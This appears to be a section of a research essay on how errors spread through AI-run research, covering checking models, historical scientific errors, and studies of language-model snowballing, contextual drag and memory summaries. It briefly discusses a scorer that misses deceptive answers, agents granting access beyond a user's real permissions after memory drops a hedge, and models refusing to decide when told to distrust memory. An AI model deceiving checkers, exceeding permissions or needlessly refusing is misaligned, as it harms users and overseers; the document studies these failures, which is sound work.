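
### How well the model fits AI-run research

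All these thresholds depend on the rule for choosing premises. Brandenberger and colleagues show that if the weight given to a result in that choice grows at least as fast as the cube of its number of direct dependents, errors can survive at any checking depth and any p below 1. All new work may then build on one popular result that is too far from the mistake for a check to reach the mistake.

AI-run programs can also grow as a chain, with each agent improving on the latest version of a method. Only k + 1 checks can then catch a result's own error: one on the result itself and one on each of the next k results. If none of those checks is done, no later check can catch the error, and every later result inherits it. With e = 3%, p = 50% and k = 5, this happens to about one result in 2,100. At p = 86%, it happens to about one in four million. Frequent checks still work well in a chain, provided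 that each has an independent chance of finding the error.

The proof for imperfect checks also assumes that the checks are independent, so each has the same probability d of finding an error, even one that earlier checks missed. With d = 0.9, three checks together miss only one error in a thousand. But if the same model runs all three and misses an error for the same reason each time, the second and third checks add nothing.

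Recall also varies between kinds of result. Ding and colleagues found that for new ideas and hypotheses, the available check is usually a judgement of novelty, which has little to do with whether the idea will prove correct. A program that checks its code very well and its hypotheses hardly at all could still have an average recall above the threshold.

The model also assumes that checks never reject a sound result. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that search for mathematical proofs, describes a system that breaks this assumption. The system required all checkers to agree and treated a checker malfunction as a rejection, so one malfunction could make it reject a sound proof. Its verifier also contaminated the memory that the agents relied on, even though no one was attacking the system.

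Even rare false alarms would matter, because agents in the model examine so many results. If each examination of a sound result has a 1% chance of wrongly finding an error, a check that covers six sound results raises a false alarm about 6% of the time. At p = 86%, about 5% of new results would trigger a wrongful withdrawal, compared with the 3% that contain an error of their own. Popular results would be wrongly withdrawn most often, since agents examine them most often. After 100 independent examinations, a sound result would have a 37% chance of still being in use. Agents could require a second examination to confirm an error before marking it, but that would lower recall, which has little room to fall.

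New work must also stop relying on results once they are marked. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) examines models in which people pass on what they have learned for only a limited time, so some learn a false finding, never encounter its retraction, and go on believing it. A shared database that shows every mark would help a group of AI agents avoid this, but the mark would not appear on a number that an agent has already copied into a summary.

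One omission makes the model too pessimistic for some research. New results in the model never put their premises to the test, whereas an experiment can fail because the idea behind it was wrong. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) analyses successive generations of studies in which new evidence does this work and nobody goes back over old findings. Suppose that a fraction c of follow-up hypotheses are true when the finding behind them is true, that none are true otherwise, and that a positive result multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by Λ. If cΛ is at most 1, the share of true findings falls towards zero over the generations. If cΛ is above 1, the share settles at

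(cΛ − 1) / (c(Λ − 1))

With c = 0.3 and Λ = 10, this is 74%, but it falls to zero with c = 0.1 and the same Λ. Good tests can therefore contain errors without rechecking earlier results, though they leave a much larger share of false findings than the one in 230 above. They also have to really test each new result, because a faulty scorer would produce evidence that looked strong but had no value.

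### Errors that no checker can see

*Grading the Graders* (2026) catalogued failures in the checking of language models' reasoning and traced every one to the checker's inputs rather than its judgement. One verifier was right in all 42 of its test cases, but in use the model being checked gave it the wrong subproblems, and it never received the final answer it should have checked. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that a similar gap can affect whole systems, when several AI scientists read the same literature, which omits null results, and partly confirm the same false hypothesis.

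To estimate the effect of such a gap with the model's formulas, suppose checkers find 97% of ordinary errors but never find errors of one kind, which make up a tenth of the total. Overall recall is then 87%, so a program that checks every result appears to pass the 86% threshold. But for the invisible errors, d is zero, so pd is also zero. If the total error rate is 3%, invisible errors enter at a rate of 0.3% per result, and no increase in p or k removes any of them. By the chain formula, the chance that a conclusion contains none is 91% if it involves 30 results, 41% if it involves 300, and 5% if it involves 1,000.

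In the one-premise model, a typical result in a program of a million has only about seven ancestors, because so much new work builds on early, popular results. Roughly 98% of results would therefore be free of invisible errors. Conclusions that combine hundreds of experiments are far more likely to be affected, so the model understates the problem for them.

A program could also overestimate its recall. If people measure recall by planting mistakes for the checkers to find, they will plant kinds they already know about, and the measured figure may be closer to 97% than to 87%.

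Only a different kind of check, such as the hand count that would expose the chatbot program's faulty scorer, can raise d above zero for these errors. Such checks may be too rare to stop the spread on their own. Invisible errors, considered separately from all others, can survive forever in the one-premise model if people check fewer than about one new result in seven, even if they catch every such error they examine. That limit assumes that people check new results at random and that each discovery removes only one path. A program could do better by directing human checks to the results that matter most, and by withdrawing every result that depends on an error as soon as someone finds the error.

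## Fields that were built on one wrong result or faulty tool

Human researchers have also had faulty scorers. In the cases below, later work relied on a home-made program, a statistical assumption, a set of altered images or a wrong proof. Someone eventually noticed each error, so we can't use these cases to estimate how many errors go unnoticed. They are more useful for learning how such an error comes to light and how much of the later work survives it.

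### A sign error in a protein lab

Geoffrey Chang, of the Scripps Research Institute in California, worked out the shapes of cell-membrane proteins that are very hard to crystallize. The best known was MsbA, which carries fats. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and calculate the protein's shape from how the rays scatter. There are two mirror-image solutions, and the sign of some small differences in the data determines which is right. Chang's lab had written its own program to process the data, and the program reversed the sign.

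The first affected paper appeared in September 2001. In December 2006, Chang and his colleagues retracted three papers in Science and reported wrong structures in two more, according to *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), a news story in the same journal. Those two had appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) and the Journal of Molecular Biology. All five papers depended on the same program, so their agreement with one another was very weak evidence that they were correct.

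Other labs had meanwhile used the structures to interpret their own experiments. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that this went on for five years. Some scientists could not publish results that seemed to contradict the structures, and Petsko knew of at least one who was denied a grant because his data disagreed with them.

The error came out in September 2006, when Swiss researchers published a paper in Nature that cast serious doubt on one of Chang's structures, according to *A Scientist's Nightmare*. Kaspar Locher had solved the structure of a similar protein. One helix in it pointed the opposite way from the helix in Chang's structure, according to the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*.

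Chang told Andrea Gawrylewski of The Scientist that he had once trusted the software's output as he would a social security number, and that he now checked it all the time. Higgins, another scientist she interviewed, saw the retraction as a credit to the scientific method. That seems generous, because other labs already had conflicting data and could not get them published. But a good deal of the work was recoverable, since a sign error in processing does not change the X-ray measurements, and the biochemical results that had looked wrong could be right after all.

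### Brain imaging and the figure of 40,000

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow across the brain. Analysis software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that all respond to a task. Noise can also produce clusters, so the software sets a threshold that should keep the chance of finding any false clusters in a study at 5%.

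In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the fMRI software packages SPM, FSL and AFNI on scans of people at rest. They grouped the scans at random and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, so any effect the software reported was false. After three million analyses, they found that the packages were too strict when testing single voxels but reported false clusters much too often. The main cause was a wrong assumption about how closely the signals of neighbouring voxels resemble each other.

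The paper also said its results called into question the validity of some 40,000 studies, which led to headlines casting doubt on all of fMRI. Nichols later explained that 40,000 was the total number of fMRI studies (Discover, *Cluster Failure*). He now thought that roughly 3,500 had used the doubtful statistics and that only some of those would be affected (Scientific American, *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*). PNAS, which had published the paper, at first refused to correct it because the change concerned interpretation, not fact, but later agreed (Nichols, *Errata for Cluster failure*, 2016).

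Headlines also reported a false-positive rate of 70%. According to the neuroscience site BrainFacts, few studies used the settings that produced this rate, and 10% to 20% was more typical for the common test of which brain regions respond to a task. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) stresses that the 70% is the chance of finding at least one false cluster, not the share of clusters that are false. If false clusters arise independently, a 70% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of 1.2 per study. In a study that also finds twenty real clusters, about 6% of the total would be false.

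Most of the literature therefore survived, and the results most at risk were weakly significant clusters. But 3,500 is an estimate of how many studies used the method, and nobody can say which of their findings were wrong. According to the corrected paper, poor archiving and data sharing make it unlikely that anyone can redo the problematic analyses.

Eklund and colleagues had reported similar results years earlier, but few people noticed or acted on them until the PNAS paper appeared. In *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2019), they answered critics of their test designs and examined additional designs.

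### The altered images in an Alzheimer's paper

The amyloid hypothesis is that amyloid beta, a protein fragment that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, helps cause the disease. In 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in Nature that they had found an assembly of the fragment, Aβ*56, in mice bred to develop memory loss. They also reported that levels of Aβ*56 correlated with the mice's memory problems and that injecting it impaired memory in young rats.

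In July 2022 Science published a six-month investigation that raised doubts about the images in this and other papers by Lesné. The Cure Alzheimer's Fund (2022) noted that such manipulation had been very hard to identify until recently, but that new digital tools were making it easier. Nature retracted the paper in June 2024. Its *Retraction Note* (2024) describes signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and says the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Ashe agreed to the retraction, but Lesné did not. *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images* reports that Ashe had at first wanted only a correction, and that Donna Wilcock, editor of a leading Alzheimer's journal, told Science that two years was too long when the evidence was overwhelming.

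People disagree about how much the field depended on this paper. BioSpace's *Scientific Community Questions Anti-Amyloid Theory* says that about 2,300 studies cite it and that it helped establish the importance of amyloid assemblies in Alzheimer's. However, BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer's therapies* (2022) reports that the amyloid treatments in development did not rely on Aβ*56, and that decades of other work linked amyloid assemblies to the disease. Experts interviewed for Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo* also thought it went much too far to claim that the field was built on fraud.

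The second view better describes which findings the treatments depended on. A citation may acknowledge earlier work, compare results or dispute a claim, so 2,300 citations do not mean that 2,300 papers depend on the result. If a drug targets amyloid for other reasons, those reasons remain even if the Aβ*56 result is wrong. Research on Aβ*56 itself is much more likely to be undermined. But a paper can influence which projects scientists choose and funders support even if no later result depends on it. Neither citation counts nor a list of drug targets can measure that influence, so the critics may be right that the paper steered the field.

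It is also unclear whether Aβ*56 exists as the paper described it. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that researchers who tried to reproduce the work questioned whether anyone could detect Aβ*56 at all, while Ashe says she has since obtained the same results. In a comment on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's research, she suggests that Aβ*56 is unstable and needs careful handling. If she is right, a failed replication is weaker evidence against the result, because the sample may have been handled badly. The confirmations she cites come from her own lab. The 2006 result has lost its original support, but nobody has shown that it is false.

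### The Italian geometers

Around the start of the twentieth century, a group of mathematicians in Rome led the study of algebraic surfaces, shapes defined by polynomial equations. In 1904, one of them, Federigo Enriques, published a proof of a central theorem about how many independent ways a curve on such a surface can move. He showed correctly that the curve could take an infinitesimal first step in each of the required directions, but then assumed that every first step continued into a real movement, which is not always true.

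Enriques later recalled that everyone accepted the proof at first. *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (Mumford, 2011) includes his account and traces the long attempt to close the gap by geometric means. The theory that used the theorem was still sound, because Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem using analysis by 1911. David Mumford, a leading algebraic geometer, judges that Enriques came close to a full geometric proof in 1936 but lacked the algebra to make his ideas precise. Others, above all Alexander Grothendieck, developed that algebra later.

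The group's work deteriorated under Francesco Severi. In a 1994 email headed *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, Mumford describes a school that began with careful mathematicians, slowly picked up bad habits and ended up publishing plain falsehoods in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1946, for example, Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where it pinches like the tip of a double cone. Wolf Barth later found one with 65. According to the Italian study *Francesco Severi* (2018), when Enriques and Severi quarrelled over the central theorem, Enriques may have had the right ideas but lacked the technical means, while Severi's replies added more errors.

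A shared way of arguing, rather than any single false theorem, brought down the Italian school of algebraic geometry. Outsiders grew sceptical and could no longer tell which results had proofs. Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the field's foundations in the 1940s and 1950s, but in 1994 mathematicians were still checking the old papers to find out which results were correct.

De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, note that the Italian school's classification of surfaces still ranks as a breakthrough, even though its methods fall short of modern rigor. They also show that these mathematicians had thought about their standards. Severi distinguished formal rigor from substantial rigor, and Enriques distinguished small-scale from large-scale rigor. A reviewer who shared those standards could approve a proof without noticing what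 a modern reader would find missing.

### Two errors by Voevodsky

The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described two of his own mistakes in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2014). The first was in a paper on *∞-groupoids* that he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. These are algebraic structures made of points, paths between points, deformations of paths, deformations of those deformations, and so on. Grothendieck had proposed that such structures could describe every space up to continuous deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to prove this for a strict version, in which the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly.

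Carlos Simpson argued in 1998, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, that the strict version cannot even describe an ordinary sphere. Take a path that never leaves its starting point. Deformations of it combine in two ways, written ∘ and · here, and e is the deformation that changes nothing. The strict rules include (a ∘ b) · (c ∘ d) = (a · c) ∘ (b · d), from which it follows that

a · b = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = a ∘ b

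a · b = (e ∘ a) · (b ∘ e) = (e · b) ∘ (a · e) = b ∘ a

The two operations are therefore identical, and the order of a and b doesn't matter. On a real sphere, swapping a and b takes a further deformation, which carries information about the sphere's shape that the strict rules discard.

Simpson showed that if two of the propositions in Kapranov and Voevodsky's earlier paper were true, its main conclusion was false, but he did not find the faulty step. Kock wrote in *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* that one of the two papers had to contain an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He blamed the delay partly on Simpson's not having found the faulty step and partly on reputation, since nobody directly challenged two well-known mathematicians.

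Other mathematicians accepted Simpson's result before Voevodsky did. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) already treats it as established. Doubts about the original theorem also kept people from using it, so little work depended on it when Voevodsky conceded. The Institute for Advanced Study's list of his publications now carries a warning that the theorem is false.

In *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry later identified a likely mistake. One lemma implies that a single diagram can represent any combination of arrows, but this seems to fail even for two arrows placed end to end. Henry thinks this mistake is easy to fix but that harder ones lie behind it. He also argues that the original claim may be closer to true than people thought, if the structures have no exact identities such as e. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture*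 (2018) gives two repaired versions of the claim.

Much more work depended on the second mistake. Voevodsky's 1993 paper on motivic cohomology, a theory that applies tools from topology to algebraic geometry, contained a false lemma. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. Voevodsky found it only in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be repaired as stated, but a weaker, more complicated one was enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006. The experience frightened him and helped turn him towards proofs that a computer can check.

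### Why important theorems usually survive

On a mailing list in 1994, Lyle Burkhead argued that mathematics had many imperfect proofs but that mathematicians had never built on a false theorem with disastrous results. Thomas Forster objected that this was a selection effect, because nobody remembers false proofs of false statements. Mumford offered the Italian school as a counterexample and asked Barry Mazur, a number theorist, for others.

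Mazur's reply, which Mumford (1994) forwarded as *False theorems in print?*, partly supports Burkhead. Mazur wrote that a whole theory collapsing because of one false step would be hard to forget, and that he could not name a clear case. He did know of theorems with faulty proofs that later turned out to be true, including one by Zariski that relied on Severi. But he added that mathematicians remember only a tiny part of what they produce, true or false. The lack of famous disasters is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary papers than about famous theories.

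One reason for this resilience is that important theorems often get a second proof. Poincaré's proof was particularly valuable because it used analysis and so did not repeat Enriques's assumption about infinitesimal steps. It shared very few premises with Enriques's proof, so it provided the kind of separate support whose value the chain formula showed earlier.

Mathematicians also choose what they build on. Ugo Morin published a paper with a false claim about which four-dimensional shapes of a certain kind have a simple description. Gino Fano later cited the paper often, but Mazur noticed that Fano used only the correct parts. Mazur suspected that errors tend to be in turgid passages that few people read. If he was right, errors are rarer in the results that people use most. The cumulative knowledge process instead gives popular and obscure results the same error rate.

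Local repair worked for Voevodsky's lemma because the results that relied on it needed less than it stated. This probably also explains why the error lasted so long. If every application used only the true part of the lemma, none would have produced a contradiction. Heavy use of a lemma is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than it seems.

Repairing an error can also be slow and laborious. Voevodsky recounts that Andrei Suslin found a mistake in a lemma in Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper soon after it appeared. The mistake left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. The repair, which replaced one paragraph with thirty pages, became public only in 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it as correct. Bloch's claims survived, but anyone who needed them in the meantime had to wait, risk relying on them, or find a way round the lemma, as Voevodsky and his collaborators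 did.

### How the errors came to light

| Error | Evidence from later work that used it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chang's program | Conflicting data, which reviewers discounted | Another lab's structure of a similar protein |
| Brain-imaging software | No clear warning | A test on data with nothing to find |
| Aβ*56 paper | Some failed attempts to reproduce it | Inspection of the images |
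| Enriques's 1904 proof | None, since the theorem was true | Objections to the argument itself |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | Little work relied on it | An independent counterexample |
| Voevodsky's lemma | None, since a weaker version was enough | A line-by-line check |

The failure of dependent work did not settle the matter in any of these cases. Conflicting data appeared in the Chang case, but a conflict shows only that at least one of two results is wrong. When one is a published structure from a prize-winning lab and the other is an experiment that contradicts it, people tend to doubt the experiment. Simpson faced the same difficulty even with a proof.

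This weakens the hope that new experiments will expose bad premises without anyone rechecking them. Experiments can do so, but only if researchers are willing to blame the premise. Three of the errors were found when someone examined the premise: Eklund and colleagues tested the software, others inspected the images, and Deligne checked the lemma. Locher's structure and Simpson's argument were new work that did not rely on the faulty result, so the error could not affect them.

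### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chang's research program is the closest match to an AI-run one. An AI-run program can also depend on one piece of home-made code whose output everyone trusts, and its agents can disregard evidence against it, as agents did in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

Errors can spread much faster in AI research. Chang's structures misled other labs for five years, but each of those labs needed months to produce a result. Agents can produce thousands of results that depend on an error in a week, long before a finding like Locher's structure could expose it. But the damage can also be much easier to repair. If the research program has kept its data and code, agents can correct the faulty tool and rerun everything that used it, which brain-imaging researchers mostly cannot do.

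AI-run programs also have fewer outsiders like Locher, who had his own crystals, or Poincaré, who had his own methods. The second laboratory in such a program is often another copy of the same model, working with the same code. The program may also lack the quiet distrust that limited the damage in mathematics. People stopped using the theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky long before anyone withdrew it, but a search tool like Schmidgall and Moor's will keep returning a doubtful paper as readily as a sound one.

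The resilience of important theorems is weak evidence that experimental work by agents will be resilient too. A false theorem can clash with many known examples, and a true one often has several proofs. By contrast, the release decision in the hypothetical chatbot program depends on a single scorer, with no second method of counting deceptive answers.

Agents could, however, copy Eklund and colleagues and test their tools on cases where they already know the answer. The faulty scorer would still pass a test on honest answers, because its fault is that it misses deception. To expose the fault, the agents would need to test the scorer on answers with a known lie after the hundredth word.

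## Why language models stick to their own earlier mistakes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next token is, based on its whole *context*: the instructions, any documents, and everything it has written so far. This process doesn't mark the model's own sentences as less reliable than the rest of the context. Once the model has written a false sentence, it predicts the next one partly from that sentence. Because text usually agrees with its own earlier claims, the model tends to continue as if the false sentence were true.

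The result can be *snowballing*, in which a model makes further false statements because it has already made one. A snowballed statement is a new error of the model's own, not an inherited one, and the model would probably have avoided it if the earlier mistake had not been in its context. The chain formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant error rate.

### Defending a wrong answer

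Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before showing any reasoning. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

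ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. The researchers then took the false claims from each model's explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of the errors did not come from missing knowledge. Each model had committed in a single step to an answer that takes many steps to find, and then wrote an explanation to justify it.

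Zhang and colleagues chose questions that would provoke snowballing, in which a model makes false claims to support an earlier mistake. When they told the models to think step by step, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Reasoning first keeps a model from committing early to "yes" or "no", but the model can still build on a mistake in its reasoning.

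### Learning from a bad example

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether past errors make new ones more likely when the task stays equally easy. They gave each model a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. On every turn, the user named a word and the model added the word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake.

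A model could also get worse because the conversation gets longer. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this decline *self-conditioning*. Increasing model size largely removed the effect of conversation length but did not remove self-conditioning, perhaps because the ability to pick up a pattern from examples also helps a model continue a pattern of mistakes.

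Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue the pattern of the earlier text. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn.

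The models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning either. This task did not require it, because the dictionary and all the words named so far were still in the conversation. But a research agent that needs the result of last week's experiment usually has to take it from the record.

Telling models to recheck their totals helped much less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the rechecking filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

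### Fewer first errors, more consecutive ones

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing within long factual answers. He split each answer into claims and had Anthropic's Claude check them by searching the web. He then compared how often Qwen3 models of different sizes made a false claim after a true one and after a false one.

| Model size | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
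|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 8 billion parameters | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The figures after a false claim are the other two multiplied together. They show that the larger model was less likely to make a false claim in both situations, though its advantage was much smaller after an error, so the paper's title is easy to misread. A larger model's errors are therefore rarer but more concentrated, so more of its answers are entirely correct and the faulty ones are worse than the average rate suggests.

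Some of this clustering could come from the subject. A model that knows little about an obscure person will get many facts wrong, whether or not one mistake causes the next. Chakrabarti found that the ratio stayed above 1 when he used only answers that contained both true and false claims, but errors could still cluster in one difficult passage of such an answer.

Chakrabarti's intervention is better evidence of a causal link. He ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer and compared the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. Where they disagreed strongly, he adjusted the answering model's probabilities to spread the disagreement more evenly across tokens while keeping its average the same. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. When he intervened only between a false claim and the claim that followed it, he prevented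 21% to 60% of second errors. The text a model writes just after a mistake therefore seems to help cause the next one. Because the method relies on a stronger model, Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper bound rather than a ready remedy.

He also tested *semantic entropy*, a way to detect errors by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much their meanings differ. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run. These later errors were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. A research program that checks only the claims a model seems unsure of will tend to catch the first mistake and miss the ones that follow.

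### How far thinking helps

Chakrabarti's results do not contradict those for the Qwen3 thinking models, because he ran every model with thinking switched off. His models also had to recall facts and write long answers in which early claims stayed in context, while the thinking models did short sums with numbers they were given. The system removed the thinking models' reasoning after each turn.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a harder test of thinking in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, each with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check every solution before writing their own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each.

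| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 82 | 83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52 | 19 | 21 |

Thinking did not protect Qwen3-32B on these problems, although it had seemed to make models in the same family immune on sums. The strongest models lost much less. On three other contest sets, the effect of one wrong solution on GPT-5's score ranged from a one-point gain to a six-point loss.

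Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues investigated why with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24 and a program can compare the structures of different solutions. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote new ones that were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it. A model can thus reject a piece of work and still follow its approach. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote among separate attempts improved.

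Most of these wrong solutions came from other models, so the experiment measures how much any error in the context influences a model, whether or not the model made it. An agent that reads a colleague's faulty draft is exposed to the same influence.

Mistakes can also build up inside the reasoning itself. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a 2026 review of errors in reasoning models, points out that longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them, so a fair test has to count both. In *FoE*, models' reflection on their own work removed only a very small part of their accumulated errors, and models reflected less often and less deeply after reaching a first solution.

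There is less evidence on recent commercial models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's accuracy on each spatial puzzle and its accuracy on the same puzzle after two wrong answers in the conversation. A correlation near zero would mean that being good at a puzzle gave a model no protection against the wrong answers. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer models kept more of their original pattern of strengths, though the correlation does not measure how far their accuracy fell. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which none of these studies covers. It is reasonable to expect a weaker effect in the newest models, but not to assume that it has disappeared.

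### Chains of errors within a research run

A deep research agent searches the web in repeated rounds and writes a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six such agents, including OpenAI's and Google's, on 100 questions selected for provoking false statements. They broke each run into single claims and planned actions, checked these against the documents the agent had found, and linked each false claim to any later errors that seemed to follow from it.

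In the OpenAI and Google agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. That figure alone is weak evidence for the researchers' view that early mistakes make later steps vulnerable, because the error that starts a chain always comes before the others in it. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third 56% of the time.

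The chains were also uncommon in the agents' plans. In the five systems whose plans the researchers could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier false claim. By comparison, 10% to 15% of the agents' claims had no support in the documents. Most false claims in these runs therefore did not change what the agent did next. This is reassuring for a run that takes minutes and ends in a report, but it is weaker evidence about a program that lasts for weeks and stores its claims for others to use.

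Agents can also settle on a view early without making a false statement. All six agents relied heavily on what they found first and made less use of later documents, even when these were more relevant. They also favored evidence repeated in many documents over equally relevant evidence that appeared in only a few. A correction that appears late and in only one document would therefore be easy to miss.

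When several agents work in sequence, an error can also become harder to recognize. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through a pipeline of four agents, from a raw fact to an edited conclusion, and GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21 percentage points. A conclusion based on a wrong number may no longer mention the number, which would have been easy to look up.

### How a guess becomes a finding

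When a long run fills a model's context, the system replaces the context with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Many agents also save notes to a lasting memory. Summaries and notes both have to leave things out, and words such as "probably" or "not yet checked" are easy to drop.

Suppose an agent in the chatbot program writes, "Method A looks better so far, but nobody has checked the scorer by hand," and the summary keeps only "Method A is better." A fresh session reads this as an established result and has no reason to check the scorer. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which an agent decides that a certain function is causing a failed test, and its summary records that it has found the cause. If the repair does not work, the summary no longer contains the observations that might have pointed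 to a different cause.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. This shows that agents act on these entries without first checking how they were established. The count does not give the share of entries that were wrong, because agents that work from summaries will also carry out entries in successful runs.

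In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with an agent that decides who may use a computer system. In every test, both products turned a passing remark that someone called Alice had been promoted into a plain statement that she was an administrator. A store that kept the original wording never did. This kind of change can cause harm even when no one plants a false remark. In one scenario, Alice really had been an administrator but lost that status in a conversation the agent never saw. The agent then granted every request that exceeded her real permissions.

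The agents' decisions depended on how confident a sentence sounded and very little on its source. When told flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the statement began with "rumor has it", four of them granted none. The scenarios were few and artificial, so the percentages will not carry over to research, but dropping a hedge in the same way could turn a tentative result into a firm premise.

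Newer models also lose track of where a claim came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for errors such as turning an outsider's report into a fact about the user. Such errors occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other avoided them only because it stored none of the claims. The error rate averaged 5% for GPT-5.5, partly because it stored less, and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all combinations, about two-thirds of the doubtful claims that reached memory had lost the limits on their use.

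Instructions can reduce the loss. When the researchers required the models to store the claim, 56% of the doubtful claims gained unwarranted authority. This fell to 10% when they also told the models to preserve who made the claim, the uncertainty and any endorsement.

The format of a note also affects whether its doubt survives summarization. In a second study, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 uncertain claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets or in a labelled field such as "certainty: rumor", and had models compress eight notes at a time into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of cases with the label and 14% with the brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56% and 41%. Even labelled doubt was often lost under this extreme compression, but at looser limits the strongest model preserved all of it.

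A label that survives does not always change an agent's behavior. In the access tests, an "unverified" label stopped some models from relying on the memory but had no effect on others. A direct order to distrust the memory made all the models refuse to decide, even when the memory was correct.

Once an agent treats a guess as settled, it may also stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that records that a software service "failed", then avoids the service and so never finds out that the failure was temporary. A research agent could drop a good hypothesis in the same way after one badly run experiment.

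Compaction does not always lower performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming and research tasks. No method, not even saving the full earlier context to a file, consistently beat letting the model write its own summary. But of the three rules the agents were supposed to follow, about one was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. A benchmark score can therefore stay level while a summary loses important information, which could include a warning about an unchecked premise.

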